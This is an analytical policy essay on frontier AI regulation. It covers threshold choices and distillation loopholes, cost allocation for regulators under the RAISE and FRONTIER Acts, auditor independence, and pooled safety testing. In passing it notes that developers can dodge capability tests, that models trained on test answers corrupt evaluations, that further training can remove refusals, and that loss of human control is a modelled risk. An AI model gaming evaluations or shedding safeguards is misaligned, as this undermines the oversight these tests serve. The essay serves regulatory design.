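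Distillation keeps even more compute out of the count. The developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers produced by a large "teacher" model, so that the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The Commission's rules count both of these amounts but not the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

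Counting a teacher model's training compute toward the models distilled from it would be worse than leaving it out. A tiny program that sorts emails would be assigned 5 × 10^26 FLOP if it had learned from a frontier model's answers, and a company that distilled a rival's model could not know what figure to report. The better remedy is to test distilled models that seem unusually capable, and for the Commission to use its power to classify models below the threshold.

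### Four measures compared

A developer's duties could be based on its compute, revenue, spending or capability. The table compares these four measures by how well they track risk, how easily a regulator can check them, how easily a developer can manipulate them, and which developers they favour.

| Measure | Link to risk | Checking | Manipulation | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate | Moderate, with access to records | Moderate | Efficient developers and those that distil |
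| Revenue | Weak | Easy | Hard, unless only AI revenue counts | Laboratories that sell little |
| AI spending | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Companies with cheap chips |
| Measured capability | Strong | Hard | Easy | Developers that test badly |

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet measure what the model can do. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one for now. It has become a weaker proxy since models began to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such models do better on many tasks when given longer to think, although their training compute stays the same.

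A fixed compute threshold also catches more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The choice of threshold partly determines which firms bear the burden. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to spare their own firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so the case for one does not rest on national interest alone.

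Outsiders can barely check how much compute a developer used, so a regulator needs the developer's own records. When developers kept their compute secret, Epoch AI looked for models whose benchmark scores matched those of the weakest models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a reasonable way to identify models that may have used that much, but it estimates compute from capability, when the law uses compute as a proxy for capability.

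Revenue is the easiest of the four measures to check. It is somewhat related to risk, because an ordinary fault can do widespread damage when a company has many customers. But it misses any danger from a model that earns nothing. Counting only revenue from AI can also treat similar developers differently. A company that sells access to a model cannot hide that revenue, but one that builds the same model into an ad-funded search engine can argue that hardly any of its income comes from AI.

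A measure based on AI spending includes developers that have billions from investors but no product. Counting safety research as AI spending, however, means a developer can move into a stricter class by doing more of it. Excluding it gives developers a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. Spending also depends on prices, so a company that makes its own chips may pay half as much for a training run as one that rents them, and appear half as large by this measure.

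Measured capability is closest to what the public cares about, but a developer can avoid a capability threshold by not testing for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, companies will have a reason not to investigate or disclose one. There is also no agreement on which results should count. The AI Act refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", a standard that rises whenever a rival releases something better. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission put off work on its criteria for designating systemic-risk models in early 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff as enforcement approached.

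These weaknesses suggest using the measures for different purposes. Compute is suited to triggering early notice to a regulator, and capability to deciding on safeguards once an outside body can run the tests. Revenue is more useful for deciding who pays.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of individual models. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company might still have to test its models, but a model's compute would not determine whether the law applied.

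They argue that compute thresholds already miss important models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through problems, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Although o1-mini almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also list questions that any rule for counting compute has to settle, such as whether to count a failed run that restarts from a saved copy, or how to treat a model that continues learning after release. The Commission has answered some of these questions, but American states could each answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

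The more important part concerns dangers that rules about individual models would miss, because no single model contains them. A developer might hire a saboteur or let a foreign government steal a powerful training method. It might run hundreds of small models as a team, each below the threshold. Or it might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model with extensive knowledge of them, which together are more dangerous than either alone.

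Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a bank can fail at any time and suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have AI developers report at regular intervals and whenever they take a major risky step, which avoids arguments about whether an updated model is a new one.

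A company might avoid a $1 billion spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Proponents of the threshold reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right, and the American frontier laws already count affiliates' revenue.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and a high spending threshold would miss those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. For everyone else, they admit that they "do not have any very good answer".

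That gap may be wider than it looks, because a company could stay under the $1 billion limit and still train a model not far short of the leaders' 10^27 FLOP. At roughly $140 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion would buy about 7 × 10^26. In practice, salaries and failed experiments would take much of the money. But as computing gets cheaper, the same $1 billion will buy a larger model each year, so a fixed spending threshold will exempt developers of increasingly powerful models. Falling prices have the opposite effect on a fixed compute threshold, which ends up covering too many developers.

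A spending threshold also needs regular revision, though Ball and Ramakrishnan may be right that legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds in general as imperfect but often necessary. They advise governments to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as update the number, and they mention user count as a possible measure.

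A law can combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for one that applies to a company if it spends enough or has trained a large enough model. Such a law would cover both a rich laboratory that relies on small models and a start-up with one very large model. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers and Anthropic's proposal apply only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a financial one, so a developer that stays below either threshold is exempt. A company could spend $5 billion a year, earn twice that from models distilled from a rival's, and be exempt from both schemes if none of its own models crossed the compute threshold.

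## Dividing the cost of a regulator

A law that covers a few large companies can also charge them for the office that enforces it. Section 1428(4) of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires the state's Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act does not define the basis for the shares. They could be based on revenue, training compute or the number of models, and might even be equal if each developer counts as one.

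The department can settle the question by regulation, since the act lets the department's AI office, DIGIT, adopt rules. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That report and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) mention the payments, but neither gives a formula. Without a formula, a developer cannot work out its bill before it registers.

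The registration statement includes little information that would help divide the cost among developers. A developer must list its main owners, its offices and three people the state can contact. The act does not require figures for revenue, compute or spending, although the office may ask for more information. Revenue would be the easiest figure to add, because every developer must already know whether it earned more than $500 million.

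The size of the total is also disputable. The act allows the department to recover "all direct and indirect costs" of administering it. WRFA reports that DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, will run the RAISE Act work alongside existing staff of the department. If those staff also supervise banks, someone must decide how much of their pay to charge to AI developers. The attorney general is setting up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and it is unclear whether any of that unit's costs count as "administering" the RAISE Act.

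Large developers also pay for the office's work on reports from other people. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and the office must review those reports, but those developers pay no assessment. Members of the public can also send in reports.

A large developer must pay its share to operate a frontier model in New York. If it pays late, the office may hold a hearing and then levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that a developer owing $2 million must pay $4 million in total, or only that the office can collect the original debt. The act's fine of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false registration statements. It would come to $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company of this size.

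### The narrower federal fee

The FRONTIER Act also charges large developers a fee without giving a formula for it, but the fee covers much less. The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to collect enough to offset the expenses of "administering this subsection". That subsection deals only with registration, so the fee does not pay for writing the rules for safety frameworks, licensing the bodies that verify them, or reviewing incident reports.

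Suppose the federal office costs $20 million a year and registration accounts for $400,000 of that. The fee would recover 2% of the budget. If four registered developers split it equally, each would pay $100,000, and dividing it on another basis chosen by Commerce would make little difference.

The office would also have no fee income during its busiest months. The Under Secretary must issue the main regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law, but developers do not have to register or pay until at least a year after that date. Once the fee is due, a developer that does not pay faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, which after ten days would equal the $100,000 fee in the example.

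*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill authorises no other money for the office. The earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, included wider powers to charge fees, and allowed the government to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The post predicts that the current bill will produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". Congress could still fund the office through its ordinary budget, but the bill does nothing to make that likely.

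### One bill, four developers

Far more money is at stake under New York's wording, because the fee covers the whole cost of administering the law. Suppose that cost is $20 million a year and four developers, which together earn $100 billion a year, must pay it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Share of training compute | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
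| Share of AI spending | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Multiplying each share by $20 million gives the bills below, in millions of dollars. The last row mixes the three measures.

| Basis | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue | 12 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Training compute | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| AI spending | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted mix | 10 | 6.5 | 2.65 | 0.85 |

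The choice matters most to D, whose bill is 25 times as high under equal division as under a revenue rule. Under equal division, each would pay $5 million, which is 0.5% of D's revenue but less than 0.01% of A's. The choice matters less to B, whose bill stays between $5 million and $8 million. A and B would prefer equal division, while C and D would prefer the revenue rule. If each paid under the rule it preferred, the office would collect only $12 million.

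The mixed rule gives revenue half the weight, and compute and spending a quarter each. Developer i's share is

s_i = 0.5 × revenue share + 0.25 × compute share + 0.25 × spending share

For A this comes to 30% + 12.5% + 7.5%, or 50%. The four shares still add up to 1, because the weights do.

A mix of measures reduces what a developer gains by manipulating any one of them. A developer that lowers its compute share by one percentage point saves $200,000 under a rule based only on compute, but $50,000 under the mix. However, the office then has to check three sets of figures instead of one. There is also no natural way to set the weights, so each developer will lobby for more weight on the measure that gives it the smallest share. For a bill of $20 million, the mix is probably not worth the extra checking and lobbying.

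Revenue seems the best single basis because it is easy to check and every developer pays the same fraction of its income, 0.02% in this example. A fee based on revenue misses laboratories with little to sell, but New York's law does not treat those as large developers, so they owe no fee whichever basis the department chooses.

Dividing the cost by spending would be odd, because B would pay more than A, which earns twice as much. Dividing it by compute would fit the polluter-pays principle better, if bigger models create more risk. But the department would need to settle all the disputes about synthetic data and distillation before it could send out a bill.

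### Whose revenue, and from what?

A rule that divides the cost by revenue must still define which revenue counts. Suppose that A earns $20 billion of its $60 billion from AI and the rest from advertising, and that the other three sell only AI. If the department counts only AI revenue, the revenue total falls to $60 billion. A's bill drops from $12 million to about $6.7 million, and B's rises from $6 million to $10 million, even though B has done nothing differently. When the total cost is fixed, any revenue that one developer leaves out adds to everyone else's bill.

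The simplest way to divide the cost would be by total revenue, which New York already uses for its $500 million threshold. But a conglomerate with a small AI division might then pay most of the cost of regulating its specialised rivals.

The department could instead count only revenue earned in New York, on the theory that the state is charging to protect its own residents. That would invite companies to dispute where a sale took place, and a model used in a New Jersey office can still cause a disaster in Manhattan.

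The cost could also be divided by number of users, which makes some sense if the concern is how many people a faulty model can reach. But many people use a model through another company's app, and the developer may not know how many. One person may also use several products. An office that chose this basis would have to specify a counting method in detail.

Whatever the basis for dividing the cost, the method should be set in a published regulation after developers have had a chance to object. If the office chose the method while preparing the bills, a developer could challenge the method as well as its own bill, and a successful challenge might overturn everyone's bills.

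### Charging for the work each developer causes

Some costs don't depend on a developer's size. The office must check a registration statement and keep a list of contacts for D just as it does for A. It could charge each developer a flat amount for registration and divide the rest in proportion to revenue. If registration costs $100,000 per developer, the four bills become about $11.86 million, $5.98 million, $1.86 million and $0.3 million. D pays about 50% more than it would under revenue alone, but far less than under equal division.

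A regulator that wants to hear about problems should make incident reporting free and recover the cost some other way. A developer that files twenty reports causes more work than one that files two, but if each report carried a fee, the easiest way for a company to reduce its bill would be to report less.

### Floors, ceilings and exemptions

A cap limits what any one developer has to pay. Legislators might want one so that no company provides most of a regulator's income. The obvious way to cover the resulting shortfall is to divide it among the other developers in proportion to their shares.

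Suppose the department bases its bills on revenue and caps each developer's bill at 40% of the total, or $8 million. The bills, in millions of dollars, change in two steps.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 12 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| After capping A | 8 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| After capping B as well | 8 | 8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The ceiling is intended to prevent dependence on one large company, but applying it to A leaves $4 million uncovered. Sharing that among B, C and D raises B's bill to $9 million, which is $1 million above the ceiling, so C and D have to cover that $1 million as well. As a result, the bills of these two smallest developers double to 0.04% of their revenue, three times A's rate.

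With four developers, a ceiling below 25% cannot raise the full amount. Even a higher ceiling may fall short if a developer leaves, so the law should specify who covers the difference. The state could pay it from taxes, which in this example would spare C and D the extra charge and cost the public $4 million if only A had reached the ceiling. Or the office could spend less, which would leave the public with weaker supervision.

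A ceiling tied to profit, unlike one tied to revenue, could excuse the developers that cause the regulator the most work, because fast-growing AI companies can lose money for years while training some of the most powerful models. Suppose no developer may be charged more than 0.1% of its profit in the previous year. If B takes in $30 billion but spends $35 billion, it has no profit and pays nothing. If the other developers are profitable enough, they cover B's $6 million, and A's bill rises from $12 million to about $17.1 million.

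A floor is a minimum payment. Under the revenue rule, a $1 million floor raises D's payment from $200,000 to $1 million, and the other three divide the remaining $19 million. A saves about $485,000, a small gain, while D pays five times as much. A floor therefore makes sense only if it roughly matches what each registered developer costs the office.

An exempt developer pays nothing, and the others divide its share. The increase in their bills depends on the rule used to divide the cost. If the department exempts D under the revenue rule, the others divide an extra $200,000, which barely changes their bills. Under the spending rule, they divide an extra $2 million, and B's bill rises from $8 million to almost $8.9 million.

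New York's $500 million threshold works as an exemption too. A fifth company that passed it by a million dollars would owe $4 million under equal division, about 0.8% of its revenue, but around $100,000 under the revenue rule. The department could shrink this jump further by ignoring the first $500 million of every developer's revenue. The fifth company would then owe about $200, because only its last million would count.

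### Who gives up what for safety

Who ultimately bears the cost of a regulator depends on how the developers it bills respond. They might raise their prices, cut their research or pay their shareholders less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies the related question of whether an AI laboratory that puts more of its computing power into safety research should take that power from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable.

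Both sources of compute allow the same amount of extra safety work, but they have different side effects. Taking compute from customers gives them less service but keeps the development of new models on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives but means the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level. It also delays better models for customers and postpones the day when the laboratory can use its research computers to serve them.

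Gan's starting scenario gives 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Development finishes after 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of human control along the way. Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in that period. Within this limit, taking compute from customers and using more of it for safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well reduces it by less than one further percentage point.

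Whether the compute for the next unit of safety work should come from customers or capability research depends on how much compute customers can use once development finishes. If they can use more than about 63.5% of the laboratory's compute, finishing early benefits them a lot, and taking compute from them now does less harm than delaying development. If they can use less, capability research should contribute as well, because a delay harms customers little when much of the freed compute would stand idle.

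The answer also depends on how much compute research already uses, because a small cut slows research less the more compute it has. Gan calculates that capability research becomes the cheaper source once its share passes 64%, even if customers could use all the compute it frees. The paper cites one frontier laboratory's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Capability research's share may still be below 64%, because the paper elsewhere puts the customers' share at up to 27 to 38%. At the top of that range, only 62% would be left, some of it for safety research.

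These figures depend on a set of assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model assumes that the danger ends once development is complete. It also doesn't include prices, so "customers pay" means that they receive less service. New York therefore can't use it to decide how to divide $20 million.

A fee on revenue makes it slightly more expensive to serve customers, while a fee on training compute makes it slightly more expensive to build a stronger model. At 0.02% of revenue, neither effect matters. But if governments charged developers billions of dollars to pay for safety research, the choice between these fees would influence how fast companies developed new models. Gan mentions that the economist Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund such research. That tax would fall on both activities, since the same chips can train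 models and serve customers.

### Paying from general taxation

The state could also pay for the regulator, as it does for the police. The benefit principle partly supports this, because an office that helps prevent a catastrophe protects even people who have never used an AI model. The cost would be small, since the $100 million a year in the earlier federal draft comes to about 30 cents per American.

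An office funded by taxes could also study a new start-up, a foreign model or a distilled model below the compute threshold without asking whether the registered developers should pay for the work. Its income would not depend on the number of large developers. Under the revenue rule, by contrast, if A left the market, B's bill would rise from $6 million to $15 million, and B would have good reason to demand a cheaper regulator.

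The polluter-pays principle supports charging the companies instead. A taxpayer with an ordinary income might fairly ask why she should pay anything so that a company with $60 billion in revenue can release its models. Tax funding is also less certain than an authorisation suggests. After Congress authorises $100 million, it still has to appropriate the money in a separate vote, and a later Congress can refuse. A legal duty on companies to cover the regulator's costs may be more likely to survive a change of government than an item in the annual budget.

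Taxes and fees can be combined. If taxes covered $8 million of the $20 million, developers would split the other $12 million under the revenue rule, and A would pay $7.2 million. Taxes could fund research and work on unregistered developers, while fees could fund supervision of the companies that pay them. This seems fairer than making the large developers pay for everything, as New York does, or only for registration, as the FRONTIER Act would.

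### Can a regulator be independent of the companies that fund it?

The usual worry about fees is that officials will be lenient with the companies that pay their salaries. In the example, A provides 60% of the regulator's income, so an official considering a severe penalty for A might wonder what would happen to the budget if A moved its business elsewhere.

This problem is more serious if the company can withhold the money, just as an auditor has a reason to please a client that can dismiss it. For its annual audits, the FRONTIER Act forbids a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the results and forbids either of them from having a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses its auditor.

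A compulsory fee is much safer. Under New York's law, A cannot choose another regulator, and it could avoid the fee only by withdrawing its frontier models from the state completely, because the law applies even to models that operate there in part. Few companies would give up that market to save $12 million. If one did, the others would pay more under the formula, so the office would not lose its income at once.

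The developers can still put pressure on the budget. All four would save money if the office had fewer staff, and with so few payers they could easily lobby together. They may also have a fair complaint, since an office that can pass on all its direct and indirect costs has little reason to economise. The legislature could address both problems by setting the budget for several years at a time and requiring the office to publish its spending. The developers could then challenge wasteful expenses without being able to cut the budget in the middle of an investigation.

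## Dividing the work and cost of safety testing

A regulator can check a developer's safety work, but someone still has to test the models. Today developers do most of the testing, and each company pays for its own, although much of the preparation would be the same at every company.

### Who tests a model, and who pays

The developer tests first, during training and again before release. Its staff write questions and tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, run the model on them, and try to trick it into breaking its rules (red-teaming). Much of this material would also work on a rival's model. For example, developers could use the same simulated company network to test whether their AI agents can break into it.

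In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's models (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Each company's models were examined with tests it didn't have to build. But the exchange covered only models that were already public, so it could not prevent a dangerous release.

The developer normally hires and pays the third-party assessors. Government testers may also examine the model. A recent US executive order calls for a voluntary government review of new frontier models for 30 days before release, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Taxpayers pay the officials, and the developer bears the cost of any delay.

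| Stage | Who does the work | Who usually pays | What one body could do for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Its staff | The developer | Write test questions and build simulated environments |
| Outside assessment | A body the developer hires | The developer | Develop methods; train and accredit assessors |
| Government testing | Officials | Taxpayers | Run secure laboratories; write tests that use secret information |

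The last column lists common costs. Running the tests on a particular model remains an own-model duty.

### How fixed costs weigh on a small developer

Automated tests can be cheap to run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs with nine models, or less than $2 a run. Those tests covered ordinary skills such as coding and customer service, and other people had already written them. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs biologists to write it, and perhaps volunteers to attempt the same tasks without the model for comparison.

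Audits under the FRONTIER Act have no market price yet, because the bill is not law and nobody has carried out such an audit. The price will depend partly on how many qualified auditors compete for the work.

Suppose a basic test for dangerous abilities costs $4 million to design and $200,000 to run on each model. A developer working alone would pay $4.2 million to test one model. That is 0.007% of annual revenue for A, the largest of the four developers that shared the regulator's bill, and 0.42% for D, the smallest. For the start-up with $10 million in revenue, it is 42%.

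If all five developers designed one test together and split the design cost equally, each would pay $1 million, including the cost of running it. Together they would save $16 million. The start-up would still spend a tenth of its revenue on one test, so it might also need a subsidy.

Small companies also worry about exposing trade secrets and losing staff time. The *Washington Examiner* article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits and data-sharing in the earlier House draft because they "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets". A leak could hurt a start-up with one good idea more than a large company with hundreds. A company of 30 people that assigns three of them to answer an auditor's questions has a tenth of its staff unavailable for other work.

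### Paying an auditor without buying the result

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's annual auditor would see unredacted records and have access to the developer's staff and systems. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and forbid copying. The auditor would assess the developer's internal controls and report any material departures from its safety framework. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

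A very large developer must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which would decide how often to report, with no more than six months between reports. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less chance to soften it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the organisation another seven to judge whether they are enough. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

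The developer would pay for both. The bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives bans results-based pay for the annual audit, so a contract that paid $2 million for a clean report and $1 million for a critical one would be illegal. A flat fee of $2 million would be legal, but an auditor that hoped to keep the client for five years could lose $8 million in later fees by writing a critical first report.

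The section on verification organisations has no matching clause, even though these organisations make the harder judgement. It relies on conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days, and those rules could include the same clause. The organisations would have another reason to be strict, since they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. An organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

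But the bill also protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposes such immunity for verifiers whose work the public depends on. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes limited protection at first, while government examiners check the same risks, and less protection once private verifiers do most of the checking.

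ARI would also have developers pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. No verifier could earn more than a set percentage of its revenue from one developer, and developers would have to change verifiers periodically. In a mature market, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A large difference between the two verifiers' findings would prompt a review.

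The second verifier is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because the government assigns it and it has no need to please the developer. A fund does little if the developer can still choose who receives its money. But paying for two examinations could nearly double the bill.

A revenue cap is difficult to apply in such a small market. With a cap of 25%, a verifier with no other income needs at least four clients, and if it has exactly four, each must pay it the same amount. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. It also believes there is no healthy market for verifiers today, so it would have government examiners do all the work at first and some of it permanently.

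The FRONTIER Act depends more heavily on private verifiers becoming available. Its assessment duty begins one year after the government first licenses a verifier with capacity to take on a client. The bill does call for an annual report to Congress on the number and independence of verifiers, so legislators would at least learn of a shortage.

### Dividing a test that some developers need more than others

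Developers that build a test together must decide how to split its cost. Equal shares seem unfair if the most capable models need much deeper testing than the rest. Economists have studied the same problem at airports, where large jets need a longer runway than small planes do.

One solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If users join a project one at a time and each pays whatever it adds to the total cost, the payments depend on the order in which they join. The Shapley value therefore charges each user the average of its payments over every possible order.

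Suppose a short runway for a small plane costs $4 million and lengthening it for a jet costs another $6 million. If the small plane's owner joins first, she pays $4 million and the jet's owner pays $6 million. If the jet's owner joins first, he pays the full $10 million and she pays nothing. Averaged over the two orders, she pays $2 million and he pays $8 million.

For any number of users, let c(S) be the cost of serving a group S. User i's payment is

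average over all orders of [c(S with i added) − c(S)]

where S is the group that joined before i. With many users this takes a long time to calculate. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found a shortcut for runways, which is to divide the cost of each stretch equally among the users who need it. In the example, the two owners split the first $4 million, and the jet's owner pays for the rest.

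Suppose A, B, C and D build a three-part test. All four need the basic part, A, B and C need a deeper part, and only A and B need the deepest. The costs are in millions of dollars.

| Part | Cost | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deeper | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deepest | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

D's payment is easy to check against the original definition. D adds $4 million if it joins first, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders. Otherwise someone has already paid for the basic part and D adds nothing, so the average amount it adds is $1 million.

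Under the Shapley value, no developer or group of developers could save money by leaving the pool to build its own test. Equal division would charge D $5 million, although D could build the basic part alone for $4 million.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that a company's size should not affect what it pays. A earns twice as much as B but pays the same, and D pays 0.1% of its revenue, over seven times A's rate. Anyone who thinks richer companies should pay more could divide the basic part in proportion to revenue instead, which would reduce D's bill to $40,000.

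The example also counts each company as one user. At an airport, each landing can count as a user, so a busy airline pays more. If each model counted as a user, and A had three models that needed the full test while the others had one model each, A would pay $13.1 million and B about $4.4 million.

The most troublesome assumption is that everyone agrees how much testing each model needs. If B persuaded the pool that its model did not need the deepest part of the testing, B's bill would fall from $8 million to $3 million, A's would rise from $8 million to $13 million, and B's model would get less testing. Because developers can save money by understating how much testing their models need, an outside assessor should decide which parts each developer needs.

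Finally, the calculation assumes that once a part exists, another user adds no cost. This is roughly true of a set of questions, but running them on another model takes staff time and computing power, which each developer would pay for separately.

### How chemical makers share test costs

Chemical companies have shared test costs by law for decades. When the US Environmental Protection Agency requires safety tests on a chemical, one manufacturer can do the tests while others apply for an exemption. The exempt companies must then reimburse the one that paid. If they cannot agree on the amount, federal regulations (40 CFR Part 791) provide a formula:

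company's share of the cost = total test cost × company's production volume ÷ everyone's production volume

If the tests cost $1 million and a company makes or imports 30% of the chemical, it owes $300,000. Under the regulations, this split is presumed fair, but a hearing officer can change it. The officer may consider, for example, how much human exposure each company causes, or whether the payment would damage a company's competitive position. Whoever wants a different formula has to propose and justify it.

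The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to share costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way. A company has to pay only for the information its own registration requires, and companies that make or import more generally need more information. If companies cannot agree on a formula, they pay equal shares of the costs that apply to them. For the four developers, splitting each part equally among those that need it would again give $8 million, $8 million, $3 million and $1 million.

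Both systems also have rules for companies that arrive after the tests are finished. An AI pool would need a similar rule, or developers would wait for others to pay. If a fifth developer later needed the basic test, it could pay $800,000, and the first four would each get $200,000 back.

Companies that make the same chemical can share test results as well as costs. If benzene from one factory causes cancer, so does benzene from another. Two AI models can differ greatly even if they are the same size, so developers can share the cost of designing a test but must usually run it on each model separately.

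If several cloud companies sell exactly the same model, one test of its abilities could serve them all. Some findings may still hold if a company trains that model a little further. A finding that the original could help design a pathogen would be a strong warning about the modified version, but a finding that the original refused to help would be much less reassuring, because further training can easily remove refusals.

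Unlike chemical tests, AI tests can also be compromised when a developer has the questions, because it can train its model on the answers, even by accident. The pool would therefore have to keep some questions secret from its own members. And if every developer relied on one test, they would all miss the same problems. Felstead values cross-testing partly because one laboratory may notice what another overlooks, so the pool should leave its members some money for their own tests.

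### The antitrust risk

Developers that test together are still competitors, and the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably be legal under this test.

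But a testing agreement can easily expand in ways that create antitrust risks. Companies that share unreleased models might learn each other's launch dates. Agreeing on a minimum price to pay for safety research could be illegal price-fixing, even if the companies spent all the money on safety. A promise to pause whenever a rival's model fails a test could count as an agreement to restrict output.

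Private parties can sue too, so companies cannot rely on the government's goodwill. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported in September on one such case, which concerns an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. The case is not about joint testing, but it may make cautious company lawyers less willing to approve a testing pool.

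Companies already have some protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, including many that involve testing. Ventures that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual triple. Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

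In Just Security, people who helped develop a proposed exemption argue the opposite. They say the research law requires formal contracts, which often don't suit fast-moving work, and that official answers often take months. The antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024. A testing pool could probably operate under existing law, since its members would sign a contract anyway and could plan months ahead. The case for an exemption is stronger for researchers who discover a dangerous flaw and want to call a rival the same day.

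Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. Its exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance to test for listed dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of human control. "Assistance" includes software, hardware and staff, so A could lend D its testers or computing power. To rely on the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that safety was its only purpose.

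The exemption fits cost-sharing less well, because it does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information". A pool that divided its costs by revenue or AI spending would need figures its members should not show each other. The older research law allows such exchanges when a venture reasonably needs them. As a simple precaution, an independent accountant could collect the figures and send each developer only its own bill. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expects rivals to need an intermediary to share safety information without breaking antitrust law.

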